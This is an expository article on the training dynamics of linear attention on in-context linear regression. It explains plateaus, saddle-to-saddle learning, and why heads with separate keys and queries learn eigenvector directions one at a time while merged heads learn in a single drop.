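# How attention heads emerge one at a time in transformers trained on in-context regression

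## The regression task and the attention layer trained on it

Transformers, the neural networks behind current language models, can work out a task from examples in their prompt while their weights stay fixed. This ability is called in-context learning. To study how training produces it, researchers often use a task simple enough to analyze by hand. The prompt contains pairs of inputs and outputs that follow a hidden linear rule, and the network has to predict the output for one more input. Small transformers that begin this training with weights close to zero tend to improve in steps. The error barely changes for a long stretch, drops quickly, then levels off again. In the simplest networks, each drop comes from a change in a single attention head, one of several parallel units that carry information between positions in the prompt.

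In *Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning in Linear Attention*, Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2025) trained one attention layer with four heads on prompts of 31 examples, with four-dimensional inputs. The average squared error starts at 1.0 and falls in four abrupt drops. Their formula gives errors of roughly 0.64, 0.38 and 0.21 between drops and 0.14 at the end, and six runs from different random starting weights stayed close to those values. At each drop, the weights of one head grow from almost nothing while the other heads stay roughly where they were. A head that has not yet grown is inactive, meaning the output would hardly change without it. Each new head lines up with one direction in the input space, in a set order that begins with the direction along which the inputs vary most.

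### The task

A single training example is a whole prompt. To make one, draw a task vector $w$, which is the hidden rule, then draw $N$ inputs $x_1, \dots, x_N$ and one query input $x_q$, and compute the outputs without noise:

$$y_n = w \cdot x_n, \qquad w \sim \mathcal{N}(0, I), \qquad x_n, x_q \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \Lambda).$$

The inputs are drawn from a normal distribution with mean zero and covariance $\Lambda$, which determines how far they spread in each direction. The network receives the $N$ pairs and $x_q$, and is trained to predict $y_q = w \cdot x_q$. The loss is the squared error of that prediction, averaged over prompts.

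Every prompt has a new $w$, so memorising a rule doesn't help. Since $w$ is as likely to point one way as the opposite way, a network that ignores the examples does best by always answering zero. A network with weights near zero answers close to zero, so the four-head run begins on a plateau at 1.0.

The task comes from Garg, Tsipras and colleagues (2022), in *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?*. They trained a 12-layer model of the GPT-2 family, with 9.5 million parameters, on 20-dimensional inputs that varied equally in all directions. Its normalised squared error was 0.02 when given 20 examples and 0.0006 when given 40. Ordinary least squares, the optimal method here, is exact from 20 examples on. Memorisation could not explain the model's accuracy, because even the best match among the 32 million task vectors used in training would have left an error of about 0.2.

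Garg and colleagues also compared the transformer with a much cruder method, which estimates $w$ by averaging the products $y_n x_n$ over the prompt. This method did far worse than the transformer, but the average it computes is the only quantity that a single layer of linear attention extracts from the examples.

### Covariance and its eigenvectors

Picture inputs with only two coordinates, each input a dot on a sheet of paper. Suppose each coordinate has variance 2.5 and the covariance between the two is 1.5, so that

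$$\Lambda = \begin{pmatrix} 2.5 & 1.5 \\ 1.5 & 2.5 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The dots form an oval cloud that runs from lower left to upper right. Its long axis points along $(1, 1)$ and its short axis along $(1, -1)$. These axes are the eigenvectors of $\Lambda$, which means that $\Lambda$ rescales a vector on either axis but keeps it on that axis. $\Lambda$ takes $(1, 1)$ to $(4, 4)$ and leaves $(1, -1)$ unchanged, so the eigenvalues are 4 and 1. Each eigenvalue is the variance of the inputs along its axis. The standard deviations are therefore 2 and 1, and the cloud is twice as long as it is wide. $\Lambda$ also turns any vector that lies off both axes. For example, it takes $(1, 0)$ to $(2.5, 1.5)$, which points in a direction closer to the long axis.

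With $D$ input dimensions there are $D$ such perpendicular axes, called principal components. We label them $e_1, \dots, e_D$, with eigenvalues $\lambda_1, \dots, \lambda_D$ in descending order. The four-head run has eigenvalues 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. Because $w$ has unit variance in every direction, the variance of the output is the sum of the eigenvalues, here 1.0, so a direction with a large eigenvalue accounts for a large share of the initial error. *Data Distribution as a Lever for Guiding Optimizers Toward Superior Generalization* (2026) treats each eigenvector as a feature and its eigenvalue as the feature's strength. In the prompts on which Garg and colleagues trained their model, all eigenvalues were equal, so the cloud was round.

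### Keys, queries, values and heads

The layer receives the prompt as a table of numbers with one column per position. Each example fills a column, with $x_n$ on top and $y_n$ underneath. The last column holds $x_q$ and a zero in place of the unknown output.

A head multiplies every column by three weight matrices to produce a query, a key and a value for each position. The dot product of one position's query with another position's key gives a score, which determines how much of the second position's value is added to the first position's output. In a language model, for instance, the query at a pronoun might match the keys at earlier names, which would bring information about those names to the pronoun's position. Standard attention first applies softmax to the scores, turning them into positive weights that sum to one. The layer runs all its heads in parallel and adds their outputs. *Understanding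 AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026) lists this additive structure as one reason transformers are suited to analysis part by part.

Linear attention leaves out the softmax. *Learning to (Learn at Test Time)* (2023) describes this as replacing the softmax with a mean. The head weights each value by its raw score and averages over the examples.

A head of rank $R$ has $R$ pairs of key and query vectors. The four-head run uses the smallest rank, $R = 1$, so the key at each position and the query are single numbers.

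### The prediction formula

The layer's prediction for a prompt follows from these definitions in a few lines. A rank-one head $i$ has a key vector $k_i$ and a query vector $q_i$, both as long as an input, and a single value weight $v_i$. At example $n$ the key is $k_i \cdot x_n$ and the value is $v_i y_n$. At the last position the query is $q_i \cdot x_q$. Multiply key by query to get the score, multiply the score by the value, and average over the examples:

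$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} v_i\, y_n\, (k_i \cdot x_n)(q_i \cdot x_q).$$

The last column adds nothing to this sum, since its value is $v_i$ times zero. Neither $v_i$ nor $q_i \cdot x_q$ depends on $n$, so both can move outside. What remains inside is the average of $y_n x_n$, which goes by the name $\beta$:

$$\beta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} y_n x_n .$$

Add up the $H$ heads, and the prediction is

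$$\hat{y}_q = \sum_{i=1}^{H} v_i\,(\beta \cdot k_i)(q_i \cdot x_q).$$

The layer's output depends on the examples only through $\beta$. Each head's output is the product of its value weight, the dot product of $\beta$ with its key vector, and the dot product of the query input $x_q$ with its query vector. Despite its name, linear attention is a cubic function of the prompt, because the formula multiplies $y_n$, $x_n$ and $x_q$ together.

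In a long prompt, $\beta$ is close to $\Lambda w$, the task vector stretched along the axes on which the inputs vary most, and the heads have to undo the stretching. For the earlier two-dimensional cloud, with $w = (1, 0)$ and a query input $x_q = (3, 1)$, the right answer is 3 and $\beta$ is about $(2.5, 1.5)$. A head with its key and query along the long axis and an overall strength of 1/4, the inverse of that axis's eigenvalue, contributes 2. A second head on the short axis, with strength 1, contributes the remaining 1. With only the long-axis head active, the layer outputs 2, which is the prediction of principal component regression with one component.

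The example also shows why the run needs four heads. A rank-one head can correct only one direction, so inputs with $D$ dimensions need at least $D$ such heads.

The derivation left out the weights that let the key at an example depend on $y_n$ as well as $x_n$, and the value depend on $x_n$ as well as $y_n$. Zhang and colleagues set these weights to zero at the start and proved that they stay there during training, because of a symmetry in the task. Reversing the sign of $w$ reverses the sign of every $y$ in the prompt, the right answer and the network's error. The terms that the extra weights would add to the output contain either no $y$ or two of them, so they keep their sign. The gradient on those weights therefore changes sign with the error, and it cancels across prompts when $w$ and $-w$ are equally common. The published proof relies on $w$ having mean zero and zero third moments,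 as it does under the normal distribution used. When Zhang and colleagues instead gave a fixed share of the prompts the same $w$, the argument no longer held, and the network partly memorised that $w$.

Many theoretical papers, including *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning* (2026), simplify the layer further by merging the key and query matrices into a single trained matrix. With enough heads, the merged and separate versions can represent exactly the same predictions, but they learn differently. The sequence of four drops occurs in the version with separate keys and queries, which is also closer to the attention in practical transformers.

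### Why linear attention became the standard model

Garg and colleagues had shown that a transformer can do regression in its prompt, but it is hard to tell how a 12-layer network does it. In *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022) removed the softmax and showed that a single layer can make the same prediction as one step of gradient descent. Gradient descent fits $w$ to the examples by repeatedly adjusting an estimate in the direction that lowers the error fastest. Starting from zero with step size $\eta$, one step on half the mean squared error gives the estimate $\eta\beta$, so the prediction for the query is $\eta\,\beta \cdot x_q$. The researchers wrote down weights with which a linear attention layer computes exactly this prediction, then trained a layer from scratch on ten-dimensional inputs. Its loss was the same as that of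 one gradient step, and its weights matched the construction after they allowed for rescalings that leave the output unchanged.

That result concerned inputs without a preferred direction. For general covariance, Ahn, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning*, proved which weights are best for a single layer. The best layer still takes one gradient step, but rescales it separately along each eigenvector, by the factor

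$$\frac{1}{\lambda_d + \frac{1}{N}\left(\lambda_d + \sum_j \lambda_j\right)}.$$

As prompts get longer, the factor approaches $1/\lambda_d$, which exactly undoes the stretching in $\beta$. For short prompts it is smaller, because $\beta$ is then a noisy average and a full correction would amplify the noise. In the run with 31 examples, the best factor is about 2.2 for the strongest direction and about 7.4 for the weakest, compared with exact inverses of 2.5 and 10.

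The same theorem explains the final loss of 0.14. Least squares would make no error with 31 noiseless examples in four dimensions, but it requires the inverse of the covariance of the inputs in each prompt. One layer of linear attention has to apply the same correction to every prompt. The run therefore ends at the best solution available to this architecture, which only approximates least squares.

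A separate question is whether findings about this layer carry over to larger models. Ahn, Yun and colleagues (2023), in *Linear attention is (maybe) all you need (to understand transformer optimization)*, reported that shallow linear transformers trained on regression reproduce several prominent features of real transformer training. *Context Collapse* (2026) names three: the optimiser Adam outperforms plain stochastic gradient descent, the gradient noise has heavy tails, and the loss surface is much steeper in some directions than in others. These similarities in optimisation do not establish that heads in a language model divide up their work in the same way. Von Oswald and colleagues expected their findings to explain only a limited part of in-context learning. The layer also cannot do some tasks. When the output is a nonlinear function of $w \cdot x$, linear attention on its own picks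 up only the linear part, according to *What can linear attention learn from nonlinear teachers in-context?* (2026).

The model appeals to interpretability researchers, who try to explain a network's behaviour from its internal workings, because they can inspect all of it. The four-head layer has 36 weights that matter: four numbers in each key vector, four in each query vector, and one value weight per head. Researchers can print these weights at any point in training and compare them with the eigenvectors of $\Lambda$, as Zhang and colleagues did at every plateau. Theorists also know what the fully trained network should compute, which is rarely true of a language model, so an explanation of what a head does can be clearly shown to be wrong.

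Researchers still use this setting to study questions that are hard to pose cleanly in large models. The Kempner Institute's *Solvable Model of In-Context Learning Using Linear Attention* lists several, including how the diversity of the training tasks and the length of the prompts affect what a model can learn in context. In *To Use or not to Use Muon*, Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026) used the same task to compare optimisers because the mathematics is manageable when the network outputs a single number.

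### Gradient flow and small initialisation

Training changes the weights by gradient descent on the loss over many prompts. (This is a different process from the gradient step on the examples of one prompt, which the finished layer carries out with its weights fixed.) In practice each update has a finite size. Theorists prefer the limit in which the updates become infinitely small and the weights move along a smooth path. This limit is gradient flow, and differential equations describe it. For any weight $W$ in the layer, the equation is

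$$\tau \frac{dW}{dt} = -\frac{1}{2}\frac{\partial L}{\partial W} = \mathbb{E}\!\left[(y_q - \hat{y}_q)\,\frac{\partial \hat{y}_q}{\partial W}\right],$$

where $L$ is the loss, $\tau$ sets the unit of time and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over prompts. For the value weight of head $i$, the derivative on the right is $(\beta \cdot k_i)(q_i \cdot x_q)$. A value weight therefore moves quickly only if the key and query vectors of the same head already have some size. Gradient flow is a good guide to plain gradient descent with a small learning rate. It leaves out the noise that comes from training on small batches, and it does not describe optimisers that rescale the gradient.

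The course of training also depends on the size of the initial weights. Small initialisation means that all weights begin as random numbers close to zero. Zhang and colleagues set this size with a single scale. The value weights of all heads, taken together as one vector, have roughly that length, and so do the key weights and the query weights. They repeated the four-head run with scales from 0.02 to 0.8. Larger starting weights shortened every plateau, and at the largest scale the loss fell in one smooth decline that looked exponential, with no steps. Theorists call the smooth regime lazy learning and the stepwise one rich learning. Practical networks often start in between, and at intermediate scales the loss curves looked like a mixture of the two.

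## Why training from small weights produces a plateau and then a drop

Plateaus appear even in very small networks, as long as the output depends on a product of trainable weights. Suppose training adjusts two weights, $a$ and $b$, to minimize the loss $(1-ab)^2$. The gradient on $a$ is proportional to $b$, and the gradient on $b$ is proportional to $a$. When both weights are tiny, both gradients are tiny, and the loss stays near 1 for a long time. Still, each weight grows a little, which speeds up the growth of the other. Eventually both grow fast and the loss drops.

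### Saddles, plateaus and stages

A fixed point is a setting of the weights at which the gradient is zero, so gradient flow that starts there never moves. In the two-weight example, $a=b=0$ is a fixed point but not a minimum, because moving to $a=b=0.1$ lowers the loss from 1 to 0.98. Moving to $a=0.1$, $b=-0.1$ raises it to 1.02. A fixed point is a saddle if moving in some direction lowers the loss. Linear attention also has a saddle where all weights are zero, because every term in its prediction is a product of weights from one head.

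A plateau is a stretch of training during which the loss is almost constant and the weights stay near a saddle. A stage is a plateau and the drop that ends it. Stages are defined by the loss curve, but a component of the network, such as a head or a learned direction, can change at a different time from the loss. Gopalani and Hu (2025), in *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*, trained shallow transformers on algorithmic tasks and found that the attention pattern improved while the loss was still flat. Intervening directly on the attention significantly changed the length of the plateau. Many heads can also change during a single drop, so the number of drops alone does not show how many heads have become active.

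### One mode of a deep linear network

The mathematics of plateaus comes from deep linear networks, which multiply their input by several weight matrices in a row, with no nonlinearity in between. Such a network can only compute a linear function, which a single matrix could also compute, but its training is nonlinear because the gradient on each matrix depends on the others. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli solved the training equations for an important special case in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning* (2013).

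Take two layers, $\hat{y} = W_2 W_1 x$, where the output may have many coordinates. Assume that the inputs have equal variance in every direction and no correlations, which is what researchers mean by whitened inputs. All the information that matters for training is then in the correlation between outputs and inputs, which a singular value decomposition splits into separate pieces:

$$\mathbb{E}[y x^\top] = \sum_\alpha s_\alpha\, p_\alpha r_\alpha^\top .$$

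Each piece, called a mode, links one input direction $r_\alpha$ to one output direction $p_\alpha$ with a strength $s_\alpha$, the singular value. For instance, in data about animals, one mode might link the input direction that separates birds from fish to the output direction that separates wings from fins.

Saxe and colleagues chose starting weights for which each mode uses its own direction among the hidden units, so that the modes do not interfere. A mode then has just two numbers, a weight $a$ into the hidden layer and a weight $b$ out of it. Gradient flow gives

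$$\tau \frac{da}{dt} = b\,(s - ab), \qquad \tau \frac{db}{dt} = a\,(s - ab).$$

This is the two-weight example again, with target $s$ instead of 1. Multiply the first equation by $a$ and the second by $b$, and the right-hand sides are equal. The difference $a^2 - b^2$ therefore stays constant during training. If both weights start close to zero, the difference is close to zero and remains so, which justifies setting $a = b$. The product $u = ab$, which is how much of the mode the network has learned, then follows

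$$\tau \frac{du}{dt} = 2u\,(s - u), \qquad u(t) = \frac{s\,e^{2st/\tau}}{e^{2st/\tau} - 1 + s/u_0},$$

where $u_0$ is the starting value. The curve is S-shaped. While $u$ is small, the factor $s-u$ is nearly constant and $u$ grows exponentially, though from so low a level that the loss barely changes. Growth is fastest at $u = s/2$, then slows as the remaining error shrinks.

Setting $u = s/2$ in the solution gives the time at which the mode is half learned. With both weights starting at $a_0$, so that $u_0 = a_0^2$,

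$$t_{1/2} = \frac{\tau}{2s}\ln\!\left(\frac{s}{u_0} - 1\right) \approx \frac{\tau}{s}\,\ln\frac{\sqrt{s}}{a_0}.$$

For small starting weights, the wait is thus proportional to $\frac{1}{s}\ln\frac{1}{a_0}$. Halving the strength of a mode roughly doubles the wait. Shrinking the initial weights has a much weaker effect, since only their logarithm matters. The formula gives these times, in units of $\tau$, for two modes of strength 1 and 0.5:

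| Starting weight | Mode strength | 10% learned | 50% learned | 90% learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1 | 3.5 | 4.6 | 5.7 |
| 0.01 | 0.5 | 6.3 | 8.5 | 10.7 |
| 0.0001 | 1 | 8.1 | 9.2 | 10.3 |
| 0.0001 | 0.5 | 15.5 | 17.7 | 19.9 |

Each mode takes the same time to rise from 10% to 90% at both starting sizes, 2.2 for the strong mode and 4.4 for the weak one. Only the wait before each rise changes. With weights that start at 0.01, the weak mode begins to rise almost as soon as the strong one finishes, and the loss hardly flattens in between. With weights that start at 0.0001, there is a gap of about 5 between the two rises, and the loss curve has a visible plateau there. Small initialisation therefore lengthens the first plateau and also separates the modes, so that each produces its own drop in the loss.

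The special starting weights are a limitation, because the modes of a randomly initialised network overlap in the hidden layer. The full equations contain a competition term that pushes the weights of different modes apart until they are orthogonal. To test how much the overlap matters, Saxe and colleagues trained a network from small random weights on 32 input patterns, each paired with 1,000 output features generated from a branching tree. The learning curves of the modes stayed close to the S-shaped solution. The curves also stayed close to it in a network whose hidden layer used the nonlinear tanh function, though the researchers cautioned that this agreement probably depends on the task.

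### From one saddle to the next

Once the network has learned the strongest mode, and while the others are still near zero, it is close to a new fixed point. The gradient vanishes there because the learned mode has no error left and the gradient for each unlearned mode is multiplied by that mode's weights, which are zero. The fixed point is a saddle because growing the next mode would lower the loss. In *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Deep Linear Networks*, Jacot, Ged and colleagues (2021) proposed that a network trained from very small random weights passes close to a series of these saddles, and that the linear map it computes gains rank from one to the next until the network reaches a minimum. They trained a four-layer network to fill in the missing entries of a 10-by-10 matrix of rank 3 and saw three plateaus, one for each saddle in their account.

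They proved only the first step, from the saddle at zero to a saddle of rank one, without needing the special starting weights of the earlier theory. The proof uses the randomness of the initial weights to rule out unlucky directions of approach. That argument doesn't apply at the second saddle, because training determines how the weights arrive there. Networks with more than two layers are also difficult because the loss surface around the second saddle has a different shape from the one around zero. Later work has proved the full sequence in certain settings, including some linear networks and some two-layer nonlinear networks on specific data. The full sequence was still unproved for deeper networks in general when *Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit* (2025) reviewed the results.

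Depth also changes how long the plateau lasts. If $\alpha$ is the scale of the initial weights, Jacot and colleagues found that a two-layer network leaves the saddle at zero after a time of order $\ln(1/\alpha)$, and a network with $L > 2$ layers after a time of order $\alpha^{-(L-2)}$. Reducing the initial weights from 0.01 to 0.001 therefore makes the plateau about half again as long with two layers, but ten times as long with three. *A Theory of Saddle Escape in Deep Nonlinear Networks* (2026) explains that with more than two layers, the second derivatives of the loss at zero vanish as well as the first, so an analysis of the curvature there can fail to show how training escapes. The number of layers will matter for attention because a merged head multiplies two sets of trainable weights, and a head with separate keys and queries multiplies three.

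### What changes while the loss is flat

The formula for a single mode assumes that the weights already point in the right direction and only have to grow. Weights that start out random also have to turn. In *Neural Networks as Kernel Learners*, Atanasov, Bordelon and Pehlevan (2021) worked out when this happens in a two-layer linear network with one output and whitened inputs. Near zero, the weights grow exponentially along the direction that predicts the output and hardly change along the others. That direction dominates after a time of about $1/s$ (with $\tau = 1$), however small the initial weights are. The loss begins to fall only later, after a time that increases with the logarithm of the inverse initial size. If the initial weights are small enough, they therefore align with the right direction well before the loss falls. Atanasov and colleagues call this silent alignment.

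They saw the same order of events in a nonlinear network with ReLU units, trained on 1,000 whitened images of handwritten zeros and ones. They detected alignment with the network's tangent kernel, a table of how strongly a training step on one example changes the prediction on another. The kernel had aligned with the correct labels by about time 50, but the loss only began to move at around time 300. When the inputs were not whitened, the separation was less clean and some of the turning took place during the drop, as it does in merged attention.

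### Merged attention is a two-layer linear network

In the merged version of linear attention, each head has one trainable matrix $U_i$ in place of the product of a key vector and a query vector. The prediction becomes

$$\hat{y}_q = \sum_{i=1}^{H} v_i\, \beta^\top U_i\, x_q ,$$

where $\beta$ is still the average of $y_n x_n$ over the prompt. Zhang and colleagues showed that this is a two-layer linear network in disguise. Written out in coordinates, the contribution of one matrix is

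$$\beta^\top U_i\, x_q = \sum_{a,b} (U_i)_{ab}\, \beta_a\, x_{q,b} .$$

The products $\beta_a x_{q,b}$ depend only on the prompt, and the entries of $U_i$ weight them. Stack the $D^2$ products in one long vector, $z = \mathrm{vec}(\beta x_q^\top)$, and stack the entries of $U_i$ in the same order. The contribution is then an ordinary dot product, $\mathrm{vec}(U_i)\cdot z$. Make these stacked vectors the rows of a matrix $W_1$, collect the value weights in a vector $w_2$, and the whole layer is

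$$\hat{y}_q = w_2^\top W_1 z .$$

Each head is one hidden unit, with the merged key-query weights as its incoming weights and the value weight as its outgoing weight. The network is linear in $z$, although $z$ is cubic in the prompt's numbers.

The earlier two-dimensional example, with $\beta = (2.5, 1.5)$ and $x_q = (3, 1)$, has four products: 7.5, 2.5, 4.5 and 1.5. The ideal weights for a long prompt are the entries of $\Lambda^{-1}$, which are 0.625 for the first and last products and $-0.375$ for the middle two. The weighted sum is 3, which is correct. A single merged head can hold all four weights, which would otherwise take two rank-one heads.

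Because the two formulas are identical, attention and the linear network follow the same path from the same starting weights, whatever the optimiser. Under gradient flow,

$$\tau \frac{dW_1}{dt} = w_2\, g^\top, \qquad \tau \frac{dw_2}{dt} = W_1\, g, \qquad g = \mathbb{E}[y_q z] - \mathbb{E}[z z^\top]\, W_1^\top w_2 .$$

The vector $g$ measures how much of the error still correlates with the features in $z$. Training can stop only if both right-hand sides are zero, and the first is zero only if $g = 0$ or $w_2 = 0$. If $g = 0$, the layer makes the best prediction available to it, which is the global minimum. If $w_2 = 0$, it outputs zero for every prompt. These are the two sets of fixed points, and Zhang and colleagues describe the second as the point where all weights are zero. Merged matrices orthogonal to $\mathbb{E}[y_q z]$ are also fixed when the value weights are exactly zero, but they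 give the same output. Training cannot stall at any other function, so the loss has one plateau and one drop.

Saxe's theory leads to the same conclusion. The number of modes is the number of nonzero singular values of the correlation between output and input. Here the output is a single number, so the correlation matrix $\mathbb{E}[y_q z^\top]$ has a single row and can have only one singular value, namely its length. To compute it, rearrange the row as a $D$-by-$D$ matrix and use $\beta = \hat{\Lambda} w$, where $\hat{\Lambda}$ is the covariance of the inputs in one prompt:

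$$\mathbb{E}[\beta\, y_q\, x_q^\top] = \mathbb{E}[\hat{\Lambda}]\;\mathbb{E}[w w^\top]\;\mathbb{E}[x_q x_q^\top] = \Lambda \cdot I \cdot \Lambda = \Lambda^2 .$$

The strength of the only mode is therefore $\|\Lambda^2\|_F$, the square root of the sum of the squared entries of $\Lambda^2$. This equals $\sqrt{\lambda_1^4 + \dots + \lambda_D^4}$, where $\lambda_1, \dots, \lambda_D$ are the eigenvalues of $\Lambda$, so all the principal components of the input contribute to it.

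### The length of the plateau and the time course

Near zero the second term of $g$ is negligible, and the equations reduce to exponential growth. Once the weights have aligned, the squared length of $w_2$ grows as $e^{2\|\Lambda^2\|_F t/\tau}$. It starts at $w_{\text{init}}^2$, where $w_{\text{init}}$ is the initial length, and the plateau ends when it is no longer small. Solving for the time gives

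$$t_{\text{plateau}} \approx \frac{\tau}{\|\Lambda^2\|_F}\,\ln\frac{1}{w_{\text{init}}} ,$$

which is the earlier waiting time with $\|\Lambda^2\|_F$ as the mode strength. For the eigenvalues 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, the fourth powers are 0.0256, 0.0081, 0.0016 and 0.0001. They add up to 0.0354, whose square root is about 0.188. With $w_{\text{init}} = 0.01$ the logarithm is 4.6, so the plateau lasts about $24\tau$. Because of the fourth powers, the largest eigenvalue almost determines the result. If it were the only one, the plateau would last $29\tau$.

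Zhang and colleagues trained the merged model from initial scales between $10^{-6}$ and $10^{-1}$. As in the separate model, larger initial weights shortened the plateau, and the largest removed it. By the formula, reducing the initial scale from 0.01 to $10^{-6}$ only triples the length of the plateau, to about $73\tau$.

When the inputs have white covariance, $\Lambda = I$, the entire time course has a closed form. In the limit of small initial weights,

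$$\hat{y}_q(t) = \sigma(t)\,\beta \cdot x_q, \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{e^{2\sqrt{D}\,t/\tau}}{\left(1 + \frac{1+D}{N}\right)\left(e^{2\sqrt{D}\,t/\tau} - 1\right) + \frac{\sqrt{D}}{w_{\text{init}}^2}} .$$

This is again an S-shaped curve, with mode strength $\sqrt{D}$. At every moment the layer carries out one step of gradient descent on the examples in the prompt, as in the construction by von Oswald and colleagues, and training only increases the step size $\sigma$. With four dimensions, 31 examples and $w_{\text{init}} = 0.01$, $\sigma$ rises from almost zero to 0.86 and is halfway there at about $2.4\tau$. The plateau formula gives $2.3\tau$. The loss over the same period is

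$$L(t) = D\left(1 - 2\sigma(t) + \left(1 + \tfrac{1+D}{N}\right)\sigma(t)^2\right),$$

which falls from 4 to about 0.56.

For other covariances nobody has a full solution, because the merged matrices change direction as well as size. During the plateau they line up with $\Lambda^2$, which for the four eigenvalues above puts 16 times as much weight on the strongest direction as on the weakest. In the trained layer they must be close to $\Lambda^{-1}$, which weights the weakest direction most. The matrices therefore have to change direction while the loss is falling, as Atanasov and colleagues found for inputs that are not whitened. This does not cause a second plateau, because the value weights are already large by then and multiply the gradient on every entry of the merged matrices. The weak directions therefore do not have to grow from almost nothing, and they approach their final values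 gradually near the end of the same drop.

### Eight heads, one solution

In their main test of the merged model, Zhang and colleagues trained a layer with eight heads on prompts of 31 examples with four-dimensional inputs. They also trained the equivalent linear network on the same data from the same initial weights. The two loss curves matched closely, each with one plateau and one abrupt drop, and the weights of the two models stayed close throughout. Runs with 32 and 64 input dimensions were noisier but had the same overall shape.

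The eight heads did not divide up the work. Their merged matrices were all parallel, meaning that they were multiples of one another. A conservation law explains why. The equations for $W_1$ and $w_2$ imply that

$$\frac{d}{dt}\left(w_2 w_2^\top - W_1 W_1^\top\right) = 0 ,$$

which is the matrix version of the constant $a^2 - b^2$. With small initial weights the difference stays close to zero, so for any two heads $i$ and $j$,

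$$\mathrm{vec}(U_i)\cdot \mathrm{vec}(U_j) \approx v_i v_j .$$

Setting $i = j$ shows that the length of each merged matrix equals the magnitude of its head's value weight. For two different heads, the dot product of the merged matrices then equals the product of their lengths, up to sign, which is possible only if the matrices are parallel. The heads therefore differ only in scale, and a single head with their combined strength would give the same predictions. It is impossible to tell from the loss curve alone whether one head or eight became active during the drop.

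In *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures*, Zhang, Saxe and Latham (2025) list merged linear attention as an exception to stepwise learning, along with linear networks that have a single input or a single output. In all of these, one unit can express the complete solution.

With enough heads, a layer with separate key and query weights can compute the same functions as one with merged weights, and training ends at the same minimum. But the separate model's loss falls in four drops instead of one, with pauses at three intermediate solutions that the merged model can also represent but never stops at.

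## What the model computes on each plateau

With merged weights, training can stop at only two functions: zero output and the best solution. Splitting each head's matrix into a key vector and a query vector creates many more stopping points. The three intermediate plateaus in the four-head run lie near three of these points, and at each of these three points the layer computes a function with a simple formula.

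### Where training can come to rest

The heads of a layer with rank-one keys and queries act together as one matrix $M$:

$$\hat{y}_q = \beta^\top M x_q, \qquad M = \sum_{i=1}^{H} v_i\, k_i q_i^\top .$$

Training depends on how the remaining error correlates with the products of $\beta$ and $x_q$. These correlations form a $D$-by-$D$ matrix, which is the vector $g$ from the merged model rearranged into a square:

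$$G = \mathbb{E}\!\left[(y_q-\hat{y}_q)\,\beta\, x_q^\top\right] = \Lambda^2 - A M \Lambda, \qquad A = \mathbb{E}[\hat\Lambda^2].$$

Here $\hat\Lambda$ is again the covariance of the inputs in one prompt. Under gradient flow, the weights of head $i$ follow

$$\tau\frac{dv_i}{dt} = k_i^\top G\, q_i, \qquad \tau\frac{dk_i}{dt} = v_i\, G\, q_i, \qquad \tau\frac{dq_i}{dt} = v_i\, G^\top k_i .$$

A merged matrix $U_i$ changes at the rate $v_i G$, so any error in $G$ changes it unless its value weight $v_i$ is zero. A rank-one head's updates depend only on how $G$ acts on its own key and query vectors. If both vectors lie in directions where $G$ is zero, the head does not change, however large the error is in other directions. A head whose weights are all zero does not change either. A layer made up of these two kinds of head can therefore stay at a point where much of the error remains.

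To find these points, Zhang and colleagues used the fact that $A$ has the same eigenvectors as $\Lambda$. Its eigenvalues are

$$a_d = \lambda_d^2\left(1 + \frac{1 + \mathrm{tr}(\Lambda)/\lambda_d}{N}\right),$$

where the trace $\mathrm{tr}(\Lambda)$ is the sum of all the eigenvalues of $\Lambda$. In a long prompt $a_d$ is close to $\lambda_d^2$. The extra term reflects how much the covariance varies from one short prompt to another.

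Now choose any set $S$ of eigenvectors and suppose that the heads add up to

$$M = \sum_{d\in S} c_d\, e_d e_d^\top, \qquad c_d = \frac{\lambda_d}{a_d} = \frac{1}{\lambda_d + \frac{1}{N}\left(\lambda_d + \mathrm{tr}(\Lambda)\right)} .$$

The strength $c_d$ is the rescaling factor that Ahn, Cheng and colleagues found for the best single layer. For a chosen eigenvector, $AM\Lambda$ multiplies $e_d$ by $a_d c_d \lambda_d = \lambda_d^2$, which exactly cancels the $\Lambda^2$ in $G$. What remains is

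$$G = \sum_{d\notin S} \lambda_d^2\, e_d e_d^\top .$$

The layer is at a fixed point if its weights meet three conditions:

- The heads add up to the matrix $M$ above.
- Every head with a nonzero value weight has its key and its query in the span of the chosen eigenvectors.
- Every head with a zero value weight has at least one of the two vectors in that span. (The zero vector counts.)

If a head has a nonzero value weight, $Gq_i$ and $G^\top k_i$ are then zero, so the gradients on its key, query and value weight all vanish. If the value weight is zero, the key and query gradients vanish because they have $v_i$ as a factor, and the gradient on $v_i$ vanishes because $Gq_i$ or $G^\top k_i$ is zero.

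Each eigenvector can be in the set or out of it, so there are $2^D$ sets, each giving a different function. In four dimensions there are 16: one with no eigenvectors, four with one, six with two, four with three and one with all of them. Merged attention has fixed points only at the functions for the empty set and the full set. Infinitely many weight settings produce each function, since doubling a head's key weights and halving its query weights leaves the output unchanged.

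The published proof establishes that all these points are fixed, but not that the list is complete. If the eigenvalues are distinct, it is. At any fixed point, summing the gradient conditions over the heads gives $GM^\top = 0$ and $G^\top M = 0$. Written out in the eigenvector basis, with $b_d = \lambda_d c_d$, these two equations imply

$$\lambda_i M_{ij} = \lambda_j M_{ji} \qquad\text{and}\qquad b_j M_{ij} = b_i M_{ji} .$$

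An off-diagonal entry can therefore be nonzero only if $\lambda_i b_i = \lambda_j b_j$. Because $b_d$ increases with $\lambda_d$, this requires $\lambda_i = \lambda_j$. If the eigenvalues are distinct, $M$ is diagonal and each diagonal entry is either 0 or $c_d$. If two eigenvalues are equal, every direction in the plane spanned by their eigenvectors is also an eigenvector, so there are infinitely many resting functions.

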